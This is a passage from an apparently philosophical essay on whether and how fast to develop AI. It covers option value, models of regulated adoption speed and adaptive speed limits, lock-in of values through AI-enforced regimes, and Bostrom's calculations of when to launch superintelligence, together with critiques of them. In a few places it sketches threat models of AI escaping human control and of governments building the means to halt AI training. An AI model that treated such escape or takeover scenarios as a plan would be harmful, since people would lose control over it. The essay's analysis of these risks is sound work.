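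Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are rare. They think the saver is a special case because she cares more about steady consumption than about the total. But many economists estimate that people strongly prefer steady consumption, so the exception may be fairly common. The exception doesn't affect the all-or-nothing choice in the AI example, but it means we can't assume that the prospect of learning always favours using less of a technology.

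### Delay can be irreversible too

Another of Epstein's cases concerns a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of better information leads some firms to buy more machines and others to buy fewer. Narain and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which choice is more flexible. A firm can produce a wider range of output with few machines if workers can easily replace them, but it needs many machines if workers can't. If flexibility is measured by range of output, both kinds of firm choose more of it when they expect to learn.

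It also isn't always clear which choice about AI is more flexible, because waiting can cause permanent losses too. The government never recovers the benefit of 1 that it gives up in the first period, and patients may die before a treatment arrives. A country that waits may also lose its specialists, or a rival may set technical standards that everyone else has to follow. If waiting carries a chance q of losing the opportunity for good, it is worth 0.8 × (1 − q), so the government should deploy now if q is above 25 percent.

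The costs of a policy can also be irreversible. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of investment in equipment that has only one use. If a government made AI companies buy special hardware to enforce a slowdown, and the danger turned out to be imaginary, nobody would get that money back.

Both choices are irreversible, but waiting is still better when the passage of time reveals the flaw. The example already counts the first-period benefit lost by waiting.

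### If people learn by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023; journal version 2024) studies how quickly a technology should spread through an economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, and if a disaster reveals this, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does. People learn about the danger only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none will come, however many sectors use the technology.

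Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO / (ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN / (ρ − gN)]

The left side is the output the sector gains immediately by switching. QN and QO are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and traps the sector. It is the product of the current probability that the technology is dangerous (μ), the yearly rate of disaster if it is (λ) and the chance that the sector can't go back (η). The brackets contain a trapped sector's losses, which are the output of the old technology plus damage (δ) that exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g converts the losses in all later years into a present value.

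In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average and trap half of the sectors that had switched. At the start, the yearly chance of being trapped is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

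| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. The faster-improving technology starts to spread sooner but takes longer to reach every sector, almost 60 years compared with about 40. It takes longer because its possible damage also grows faster, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them.

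The second reason is convincing only for a society that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The household in the model lives forever, whereas many people alive today would miss most of the benefits if adoption took 60 years. The case for slower adoption also depends on the damage growing in proportion to capability and exceeding the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their parameters are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years depend too much on these assumptions to be treated as recommendations.

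In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they ignore harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax tailored to each sector would correct both mistakes. If a government doesn't know enough to tailor taxes, it can still help by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

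The assumption about learning is the most doubtful part. In the slower-growing case, no sector should use the technology for about the first 18 years, yet people's estimate of the danger falls by more than half over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before the technology is fully rolled out. That is reasonable for flaws that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for flaws that appear only when millions of people use the system.

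### If people learn by doing

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article published in 2025. In his model, the chance of discovering in the first period that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If 10 percent of the economy adopts a harmful system, the chance of discovering the harm in that period is only 10 percent.

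This makes the small trial in the example far less useful. If a 10 percent trial reveals no flaw, the chance that there is one falls only from 20 percent to about 18 percent, which is still too high to justify full deployment. The government would therefore keep the trial at its original size whatever the result, and would get 0.06 instead of 0.78.

| Share deployed in the first period | Value if any use reveals a flaw | Value if the chance of revealing it equals the share |
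|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 92% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If any amount of use, however small, would reveal the flaw, the trial should be as small as possible. Under Gans's assumption, however, the best first step is to deploy the system to about 92 percent of users.

Gans finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, most clearly when people can reverse it. Every additional user then brings both benefits and information, and nobody is stuck with a harmful system. Accepting an early loss in order to learn can even be worthwhile. Suppose people can withdraw the system after the first period, but a flawed system yields minus 6 in that period too. Deploying the system then loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but the government learns whether it is flawed and gains an average of 0.8 in the second, for a net gain of 0.4.

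If nobody can reverse adoption, the effect of the prospect of learning depends on what people would have done without it. Optimists, who would have deployed without it, become more cautious, as the move from 100 to 92 percent shows. Pessimists may become bolder. If the chance of a flaw were 29 percent, they would refuse full deployment without learning, which would be worth −0.03, but deploying to 79 percent of users, with a good chance of exposing the flaw, would be worth 0.05.

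Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will write malicious software but, as Gans says, they can't easily test how people will change their behaviour once everyone has the technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people across a country argue. His model is meant for familiar harms like this, such as misinformation and lost jobs. But if an AI system might escape human control, learning by wide deployment is a terrible plan, because the first clear evidence of the danger could be a catastrophe.

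The information gained from a small trial has to be worth the trial's cost. Tewari (2026) makes this point about private firms in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, arguing that they should choose a pilot over waiting only if it builds skills worth more than the pilot costs.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after wide use and enough time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down.

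They assume that the company is more willing to take risks than society is. It gains and loses when society does, but it keeps an unusually large share of big gains or bears only part of the losses. Suppose that a company in the two-period example gets all the benefit and bears only a third of the harm. Deploying now is worth 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 to the company, compared with 0.8 for waiting. It will therefore deploy now, even if the flaw would come to light without deployment and society would do better to wait.

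The regulator doesn't know how much of the harm the company bears or what the company's researchers have discovered. It can use taxes, caps or any mixture of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which rule gives society the best result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks. Their answer is an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then makes that path the cap. The company pays nothing as long as it stays at or below the cap, and it may never exceed it. The cap changes as the regulator learns more. In the example, if the flaw becomes apparent with time alone, the cap is zero in the first period. In the second, it rises to 100 percent if the system is sound and stays at zero if it is flawed.

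The cap guarantees at least what the regulator could achieve alone, and no rule can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the company scales up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short of the cap despite being more willing than society to take risks, it must see a danger that makes caution better for society too.

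A moderate tax doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose the regulator charges 0.7 for deploying in the first period. The company that bears a third of the harm now expects 0.7 from deploying and 0.8 from waiting, so it waits. But a company that bears only a tenth of the harm expects 1.68 − 0.7 = 0.98 from deploying, so it deploys. The regulator could raise the tax until no company would pay it, but such a tax would have the same effect as a cap.

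A regulator who plans for the worst case can't simply take a company's word that its system is sound. If the company already knows that it is, a first-period cap of zero makes society lose a benefit of 1. A regulator who knew which companies to trust could do better on average.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator will still want to follow it at every later stage. Colombia's gradual tariff reform failed partly because the government doubted that firms would believe in it. A fixed five-year pause on AI would have a similar weakness. If scientists showed after two years that the systems were safe, the government would want to end the pause early, and companies would know this from the start. Companies might also speed up or hold back to influence the next rule. An adaptive speed limit avoids the problem because the cap at each stage is the one the regulator would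 choose at that point. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, no other rule is time-consistent and also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

The proof relies on the company being more willing than society to take risks, which isn't always true. A company might hold back a harmless technology to protect sales of an older product, and the delay would hurt everyone else. The proof also relies on irreversibility, because holding back keeps an option open only if nobody can scale the technology down later. The model has only one company, and a regulator that shares society's interests and can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

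Waiting can also give people time to make a dangerous technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as this doesn't get easier at larger scale. In the example, suppose safety work in the first period halves the chance of a flaw, but nobody learns whether one remains. Deploying in the second period is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 from deploying now. If people also learn by then whether a flaw remains, waiting is worth 0.9. So even quite successful safety work may not justify a delay unless people can tell whether it has succeeded.

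Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause, now seems premature. In their judgment, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This is weak evidence against the letter, because a bad gamble can turn out well. In the example, a government that waits to see whether there is a flaw will find none four times out of five, but waiting was still the right choice.

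### Small steps as tests

These models support a pro tanto duty to scale up gradually when a mistake would be serious and irreversible, a smaller step would reveal it, and people would act on what they learned. The moral premise is that nobody should expose others to such a mistake if they could discover it first with a reasonable sacrifice. In the example, a 10 percent trial gives up 0.9 of benefit in the first period and avoids an average loss of 1.08 in the second. A company that bears only a third of the harm would skip the trial for its own profit, and society would be right to stop it from doing so.

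A duty to learn from each step before taking the next requires waiting only as long as the learning takes. If a hospital ward can discover a diagnostic system's errors in two weeks, the hospital may expand its use after two weeks, and waiting another year would only deprive patients of it. Some harms, such as cancers caused by asbestos, take much longer to appear, and then the same duty can require waiting for years. A company that adds a year between steps but studies nothing during that year does not make its technology any safer.

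A gradual change can also violate this duty. If a capability doubles every four months but its harmful effects take a year to show, developers take each step before they can learn from the previous one, even if the steps are tiny. Measuring the capability more often would not help, so developers would have to slow down unless someone found a quicker test for the effects.

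## Keeping choices open for later generations

Someone who owns a woodland has a reason not to fell it too soon, because she can fell it later but can't quickly grow it back. If she ignores that reason, she may regret it, but she wrongs nobody. If she is looking after the woodland for a niece who will inherit it, felling it may wrong the niece. Option value can likewise create a duty when other people have a claim to the choice. The argument for slowing AI on behalf of later generations goes like this:

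1. Later people have a claim to shape the world they live in.
2. Some technological developments would permanently close many of their choices.
3. Slowing these developments keeps those choices open.
4. So people now have a pro tanto duty to slow them.

Samuel Butler put an early version of this argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise on machines from an imaginary country. Its writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any machine that exists, and asks whether people should check this movement "while we can still check it". He would even destroy the most advanced machines in use, though he admits they are harmless. Butler was at least partly joking, but the reasoning is serious. If people are about to lose the power to stop the machines' successors, it doesn't matter that today's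 machines do no damage. The Erewhonians eventually destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

### Options as an inheritance

The first premise owes a great deal to the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who set out a theory of fairness between generations in a 1989 book. Her *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations* applies the theory to rivers and aquifers. She regards each generation as both a beneficiary and a trustee of the planet. To work out what is fair, she borrows an idea from John Rawls and asks what rules people would want if they didn't know which generation they belonged to.

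One of her principles is the conservation of options. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) explains that each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it doesn't "unduly restrict" the options of later ones. For example, people burned off natural gas from deposits that also contained helium before they realised helium was valuable. *Valuing the Environment* adds that, in her view, people shouldn't try to predict what later generations will need. This makes the principle useful for AI, since nobody knows what people in 2200 will want from it.

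Brown Weiss doesn't ask people to maximise diversity, and she thinks that neither present nor future generations should have to sacrifice greatly for the other. She counts desalination technology among the options for supplying fresh water, and suggests that a generation that empties an aquifer may owe its successors research into alternatives. Anyone who applies her principle to AI therefore has to count the choices that AI would open, such as treatments for currently incurable diseases, as well as the choices it would close.

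Every generation also closes some choices simply by living. If people build a city on a plain, their grandchildren can't decide whether to leave the plain empty. Lukas Meyer's *Intergenerational Justice* (2008) points out that people alive now could reduce later people's options to "an inadequate range", while people in the remote future can't do anything comparable to people alive now. The first premise is most plausible as a claim against reducing options that far. Later people can't reasonably demand every option that we have, but they can object if we leave them almost none.

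### Lock-in

Writers on AI call the permanent closing of choices "lock-in". *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, takes its definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in can be good, as it would be if every country destroyed its nuclear weapons and nobody could ever rebuild them.

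Many rulers have tried to control the future and failed, because they died or their successors wanted something else. MacAskill argues that AI could remove these obstacles. Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and puts that system in charge of the police and the army. It stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working system learns, the government reloads the original to check that it still has the same goal. If the government could also choose the values of the AI systems and people in each new generation, it might not need a secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of the government.

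Lock-in could also happen gradually. MacAskill imagines a government that can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime had a 10 percent chance of collapsing in each term, it would still have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, a total of more than 10,000 years because each term is twice as long as the one before. As with gradual disempowerment, people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

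Extinction would close off the most choices, but MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond existential risk* (2026) that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in even if humanity survives. How likely this is remains very uncertain. MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, but he has no data to support the figure. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time, but they also protected slavery in the Constitution, and later Americans abolished it. The example therefore supports the first premise better than the second, since it is very good that the founders couldn't lock in everything they agreed on.

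### More time for each decision

The best support for the third premise is the number of choices that people may have to make in a short time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, for example about new weapons, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds.

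Suppose a century of progress normally raises 20 such questions, or one every five years. If the same progress takes only five years, a new question comes up every three months. A parliament that needs two years to study each one would leave most of them to be settled by default. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that slowing progress as a whole would delay many of these decision points at once and give institutions more time to react.

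AI advisers could help the parliament think faster, which would weaken this argument. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the challenges to later AI systems. Some questions would come up before the advisers were good enough to help, and one of the earliest would be how far to trust the advisers.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much longer period for thought. *What is existential security* quotes at length the passages in which he divides humanity's future into three phases. First, people reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or another permanent disaster is low and stays low. They then have "room to breathe", a phrase *For A Deep Reflection* quotes from Ord, and enter the Long Reflection, when they work out which possible future would be best. They set out to achieve that future only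 afterwards. Other philosophers have imagined the reflection lasting tens of thousands of years.

Ord is right to put security first. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years. If the risk began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of survival would never fall below about 90 percent, however long the reflection lasted. Ord's plan therefore doesn't imply that people should halt AI now and start reflecting. If AI could help make humanity secure, slowing it might postpone the reflection.

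Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could ever reach such a period. Some authority would have to restrain everyone who preferred to act, such as a group that wanted to settle other planets. It would also have to decide whether parents could alter their children's genes in the meantime. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the objection that people would thus have to make the decisions they had meant to postpone. It also describes a conflict between reducing risk and keeping moral choices open. Worldwide surveillance, for instance, might stop someone from releasing a deadly virus but also help a government stay in power indefinitely.

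These are strong objections to a planned reflection lasting thousands of years, but they don't show that people should settle large questions in a hurry. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes the more general aim of a society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Its provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and keeping a wide variety of futures possible. MacAskill compares this society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do and gets a good education. She would have fewer options if she stayed at home until she had made up her mind, which suggests that delay is often the wrong way to keep options open.

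### When slowing does not keep a choice open

Butler's writer supposes that machines made their great strides in about a thousand years and that the world may last another twenty million. If people slowed the development of machines to a tenth of its speed, the next strides of the same size would take 10,000 years, or one two-thousandth of the time remaining. The generations living in those 10,000 years would benefit by keeping their choice, but later generations would still lose it unless someone used the extra time to prevent that.

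Slowing technology can also close off choices for later generations. Suppose a dictator needs 15 more years to build a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow, and that in 10 years new AI tools would let his opponents communicate without censorship. If foreign governments slow AI by a decade, he finishes before those tools arrive. But if his surveillance depends on AI, the same slowdown might deprive him of the AI he needs. The effect depends on which applications people slow and who controls them.

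Moorhouse argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some deals must be made early, because they benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of being the first to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. Each would rather be sure of half the benefits than gamble on all or nothing, so both are willing to promise to share. Once one of them has clearly won, it no longer has that reason to promise anything. A binding agreement would close some choices to later generations without asking them, but it might leave those generations far more freedom than a world with a single ruler would.

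Another difficulty is that later people may choose badly. Suppose people could settle a question now with a result worth 60, or leave it open for a result worth 100 if later people choose well and nothing if they choose badly. Leaving it open is better on average only if later people have more than a 60 percent chance of choosing well. This weakens the case from option value more than it weakens the first premise, because people can have a claim to make choices that others expect them to get wrong. Parents have no right to choose their adult daughter's husband, even if they would choose better. But the claim doesn't extend to wronging others, so nobody owes later generations the option of enslaving one another.

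MacAskill observes that people in power may think it reckless not to lock in their own values. A liberal government that fears a fascist takeover would reason this way, but so would a fascist government that fears liberals. Confidence in one's own values is therefore a poor reason for making them permanent.

A partial solution is to make decisions that expire. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. It considers this especially suitable for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. The satellite network Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join the United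 States in the project. Its members started to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. But an expiry date is useful only if the people in power respect it, and a government close to lock-in escape velocity could cancel it.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The first premise gives later people a claim, but the pace of technology partly determines who those people will be. Suppose fast AI development leads to a locked-in world, where a woman called Ana is born in 2150. With slower development, her great-grandparents would have taken different jobs and married other people, so she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, the faster pace hasn't made her worse off, so it is hard to explain how anyone wronged her. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

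The legal scholar Gregory Scott Crespi expects that, as more people think about the problem, some will become less willing to sacrifice for distant generations. He thinks people may then keep sacrificing as much as they do now only if they accept religious premises, or secular moral premises that don't judge acts by their consequences.

Brown Weiss replies that these rights belong to generations and don't depend on how many people will live or who they will be. This leaves open how people can wrong a generation if they make none of its members worse off. But people can violate a right without making its holder worse off. If the police secretly read a woman's letters and find nothing, she may lose nothing, but they have still wronged her. Ana could say something similar about the people who left her no say in how to run her society.

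Parfit considered an appeal to rights and suggested that someone who is glad to be alive might waive hers. Ana might do so sincerely. In MacAskill's scenario, though, the regime has designed its citizens to approve of the regime, so a waiver from one of them is worth very little.

On an impersonal view, most of the problem disappears. A future in which people can correct their mistakes is better than one in which they can't, whoever lives in it. People would then have a duty to bring about the better future, although they wouldn't owe it to Ana in particular.

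The non-identity problem also doesn't arise for people who are already alive. A child born in 2026 will be 34 in 2060, and the pace of AI after her birth can't affect which child was born. If lock-in comes within a few decades, it will close choices for billions of existing people, who can object that they would otherwise have had those choices. So the sooner lock-in comes, the less the non-identity problem matters. An awkward consequence is that delaying lock-in until all these people have died would fully answer their complaint but might do nothing for anyone born later.

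### Duties that protect choices directly

Postponing a particular irreversible step while the rest of the technology goes ahead protects later people's choices more directly than a general slowdown does. Forethought suggests that new space treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, because whoever reached other stars first might be able to hold them indefinitely. Nobody can make that journey yet, so people alive now would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this.

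People could also have a duty to keep AI systems removable, since being able to withdraw a flawed system in time can be much more valuable than delaying its deployment. A bank that uses AI to approve loans could keep its old procedure and use it for one week a year to check that it still works. Such a duty would slow adoption only where there was no working alternative. However, removability does require holding back some systems altogether. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies, so the developer has to test the model's safety first.

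Preserving human skills and institutions mostly takes money. If hospitals stopped training radiologists in 2030, the last ones would retire in about 2065, but many of those able to teach would have left long before. A government could pay for some trainees to keep learning to read scans without AI, however fast the technology improved. It would need to slow adoption only if trainees could no longer get enough practice because hospitals had given all the real cases to machines. Courts and elections need similar protection, since later generations can't use their options without a way to make decisions together.

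The duty closest to Butler's warning is to build the ability to stop before anyone needs it. To halt the training of a dangerous AI system, a government has to know where the large data centres are, have the legal power to close them, and employ inspectors who can check that they have closed. It also has to make sure that hospitals and power stations can run without the system, or it will never dare to use its powers. These powers could also help someone take control. Forethought warns that plans relying on a single leading country or project increase the risk of autocracy, and an office that could switch off everyone else's AI would create a similar danger. Several independent bodies could share the power, though they would probably act more slowly in an emergency.

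The duty to keep choices open for later generations requires slowing AI only if the danger would otherwise arrive before the means of stopping it. Suppose a government needs three years to build those means. If a capability would become too dangerous to leave unchecked after two years, developers have to delay it by at least one year. If it would take five years to become that dangerous, they don't need to delay it, as long as the government starts building within two years.

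## What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If AI could cure most of what kills them, slowing it to protect later generations would mean that some people alive now die sooner. Whether that is fair to them depends on how many lives faster AI would save and how likely faster AI is to kill people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

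Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because a patient who refuses the surgery dies anyway, while someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes on living.

### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring treatments for ageing, and that everyone's yearly chance of dying would then stay at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

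Suppose that launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, for example, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40, although nine times out of ten everyone would die immediately.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait.

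### How long to wait

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. After one year the risk is 18 percent, but about 2.5 percent of people have died. The average person's chance of living to enjoy the new treatments is 80 percent if people launch now. If they wait a year, it is 0.975 × 0.82, which is also about 80 percent, so waiting gains almost nothing. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting a year raises that chance from 50 to about 54 percent.

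Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it (0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

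An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If research removes 90 percent each year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes 1 percent, the best delay is zero, because the deaths during a wait would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

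Bostrom then adds three assumptions. People may care less about later years of life. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years for about as much as 18. Life after superintelligence may also be twice as good as life now. And people may be averse to risk, so that doubling the years they can expect is worth less than twice as much to them. In the table, each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left. The first row follows from Bostrom's formulas for a choice between launching now and never launching, and the delays are based on the assumption that research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

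| | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| Best delay, starting risk 5% | none | none | none | none |
| Best delay, starting risk 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| Best delay, starting risk 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
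| Best delay, starting risk 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The 97 percent figure is evidently sensitive to discounting, since an ordinary discount rate cuts it to less than half. The delays are also much longer than the six months the 2023 open letter asked for, at least for people who think the risk is 50 percent or more.

But even in the last column, if the risk started at 50 percent, people would wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21 percent chance that everyone would die. Bostrom assumes mild risk aversion, under which a person would take a 40 percent chance of dying today in exchange for a 60 percent chance of doubling the value of her remaining years. He took this level of risk aversion from health economics studies of how people value a longer life, but I doubt that many people would accept that bargain, let alone one that might kill their children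 too.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, researchers remove about 30 percent of the remaining risk in less than four months, a reduction that would have taken seven years at the earlier rate. They remove another 25 percent over the following year, and then progress slows again.

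In this scenario the best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent. If people could also choose how soon to build the system, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that at either level of risk they should build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and Bostrom chose the rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. His model also assumes that all the danger from AI comes at launch, but a very capable system might do serious damage while researchers were still testing it. The advice also requires someone to be able to pause. Bostrom says the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

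He also considers what happens if researchers can test the system. In his model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time, so it usually passes. Even weak tests like these help, because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

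An early pause may delay the benefits by less than the length of the pause, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A pause at the start of the process has this effect in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If a one-year pause postponed superintelligence by eight months, about 41 million people would die during the delay, compared with 62 million over a full year. But safety researchers would also gain only eight months.

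### Old and young

People of different ages have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average of 40 remaining years hides. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that someone who expects to live five more years should want to launch at once, even if the risk started at 60 percent. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about four years.

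Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch of superintelligence, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The argument depends on who counts as worst-off. If a life is more or less complete at 70, the young have the stronger claim, because an early launch might kill them before they reach that age. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

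His reply explains why an old person could reasonably want many more years, but not why it is permissible for her to expose a ten-year-old to a 20 percent risk of death to get them.

### What people want and whether they agree

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but very little else that they want. He thinks most people would find the question absurd if asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but it fits the fact that few people would accept the gambles that Bostrom's risk aversion allows.

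Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. As Häggström points out, this leaves out concern for people who are not yet born. That concern isn't offset, because those people can't have wishes about anyone alive today.

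Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answers a similar complaint in the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says a surgical patient makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the options to help her choose. That is true, but a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

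The sharpest disagreement is about leaving out future generations. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that readers will still take as advice. In reply to other critics, Bostrom says that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it is worth working out what one part of a complicated ethics implies. He also says in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that anyone who cites the calculation as a reason to hurry must first defend the view that future generations don't count.

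That would be hard to defend. One commenter in the same discussion imagines earlier generations reasoning this way. Each would have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of its own immortality, and one of them would probably have lost.

### Killing 97 percent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Either way, the average person gets 3 percent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly better than 40. Critics object that the model would equally justify killing 97 percent of people to give the rest very long lives, which almost everyone would regard as an atrocity.

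The gamble may be even worse than the atrocity. If 3 percent of people survived the atrocity, about 250 million could have children and rebuild, but nobody would survive if the gamble failed.

Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when its risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and a failed launch would at least affect everyone equally.

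The reply addresses the 97 percent figure but not the whole objection. The more cautious model still allows a launch at a risk of about 21 percent, or about 1.7 billion expected deaths. A company that launched a system knowing it had a one in five chance of killing everyone would be doing much more than allowing technology to progress.

### If superintelligence does not deliver long life

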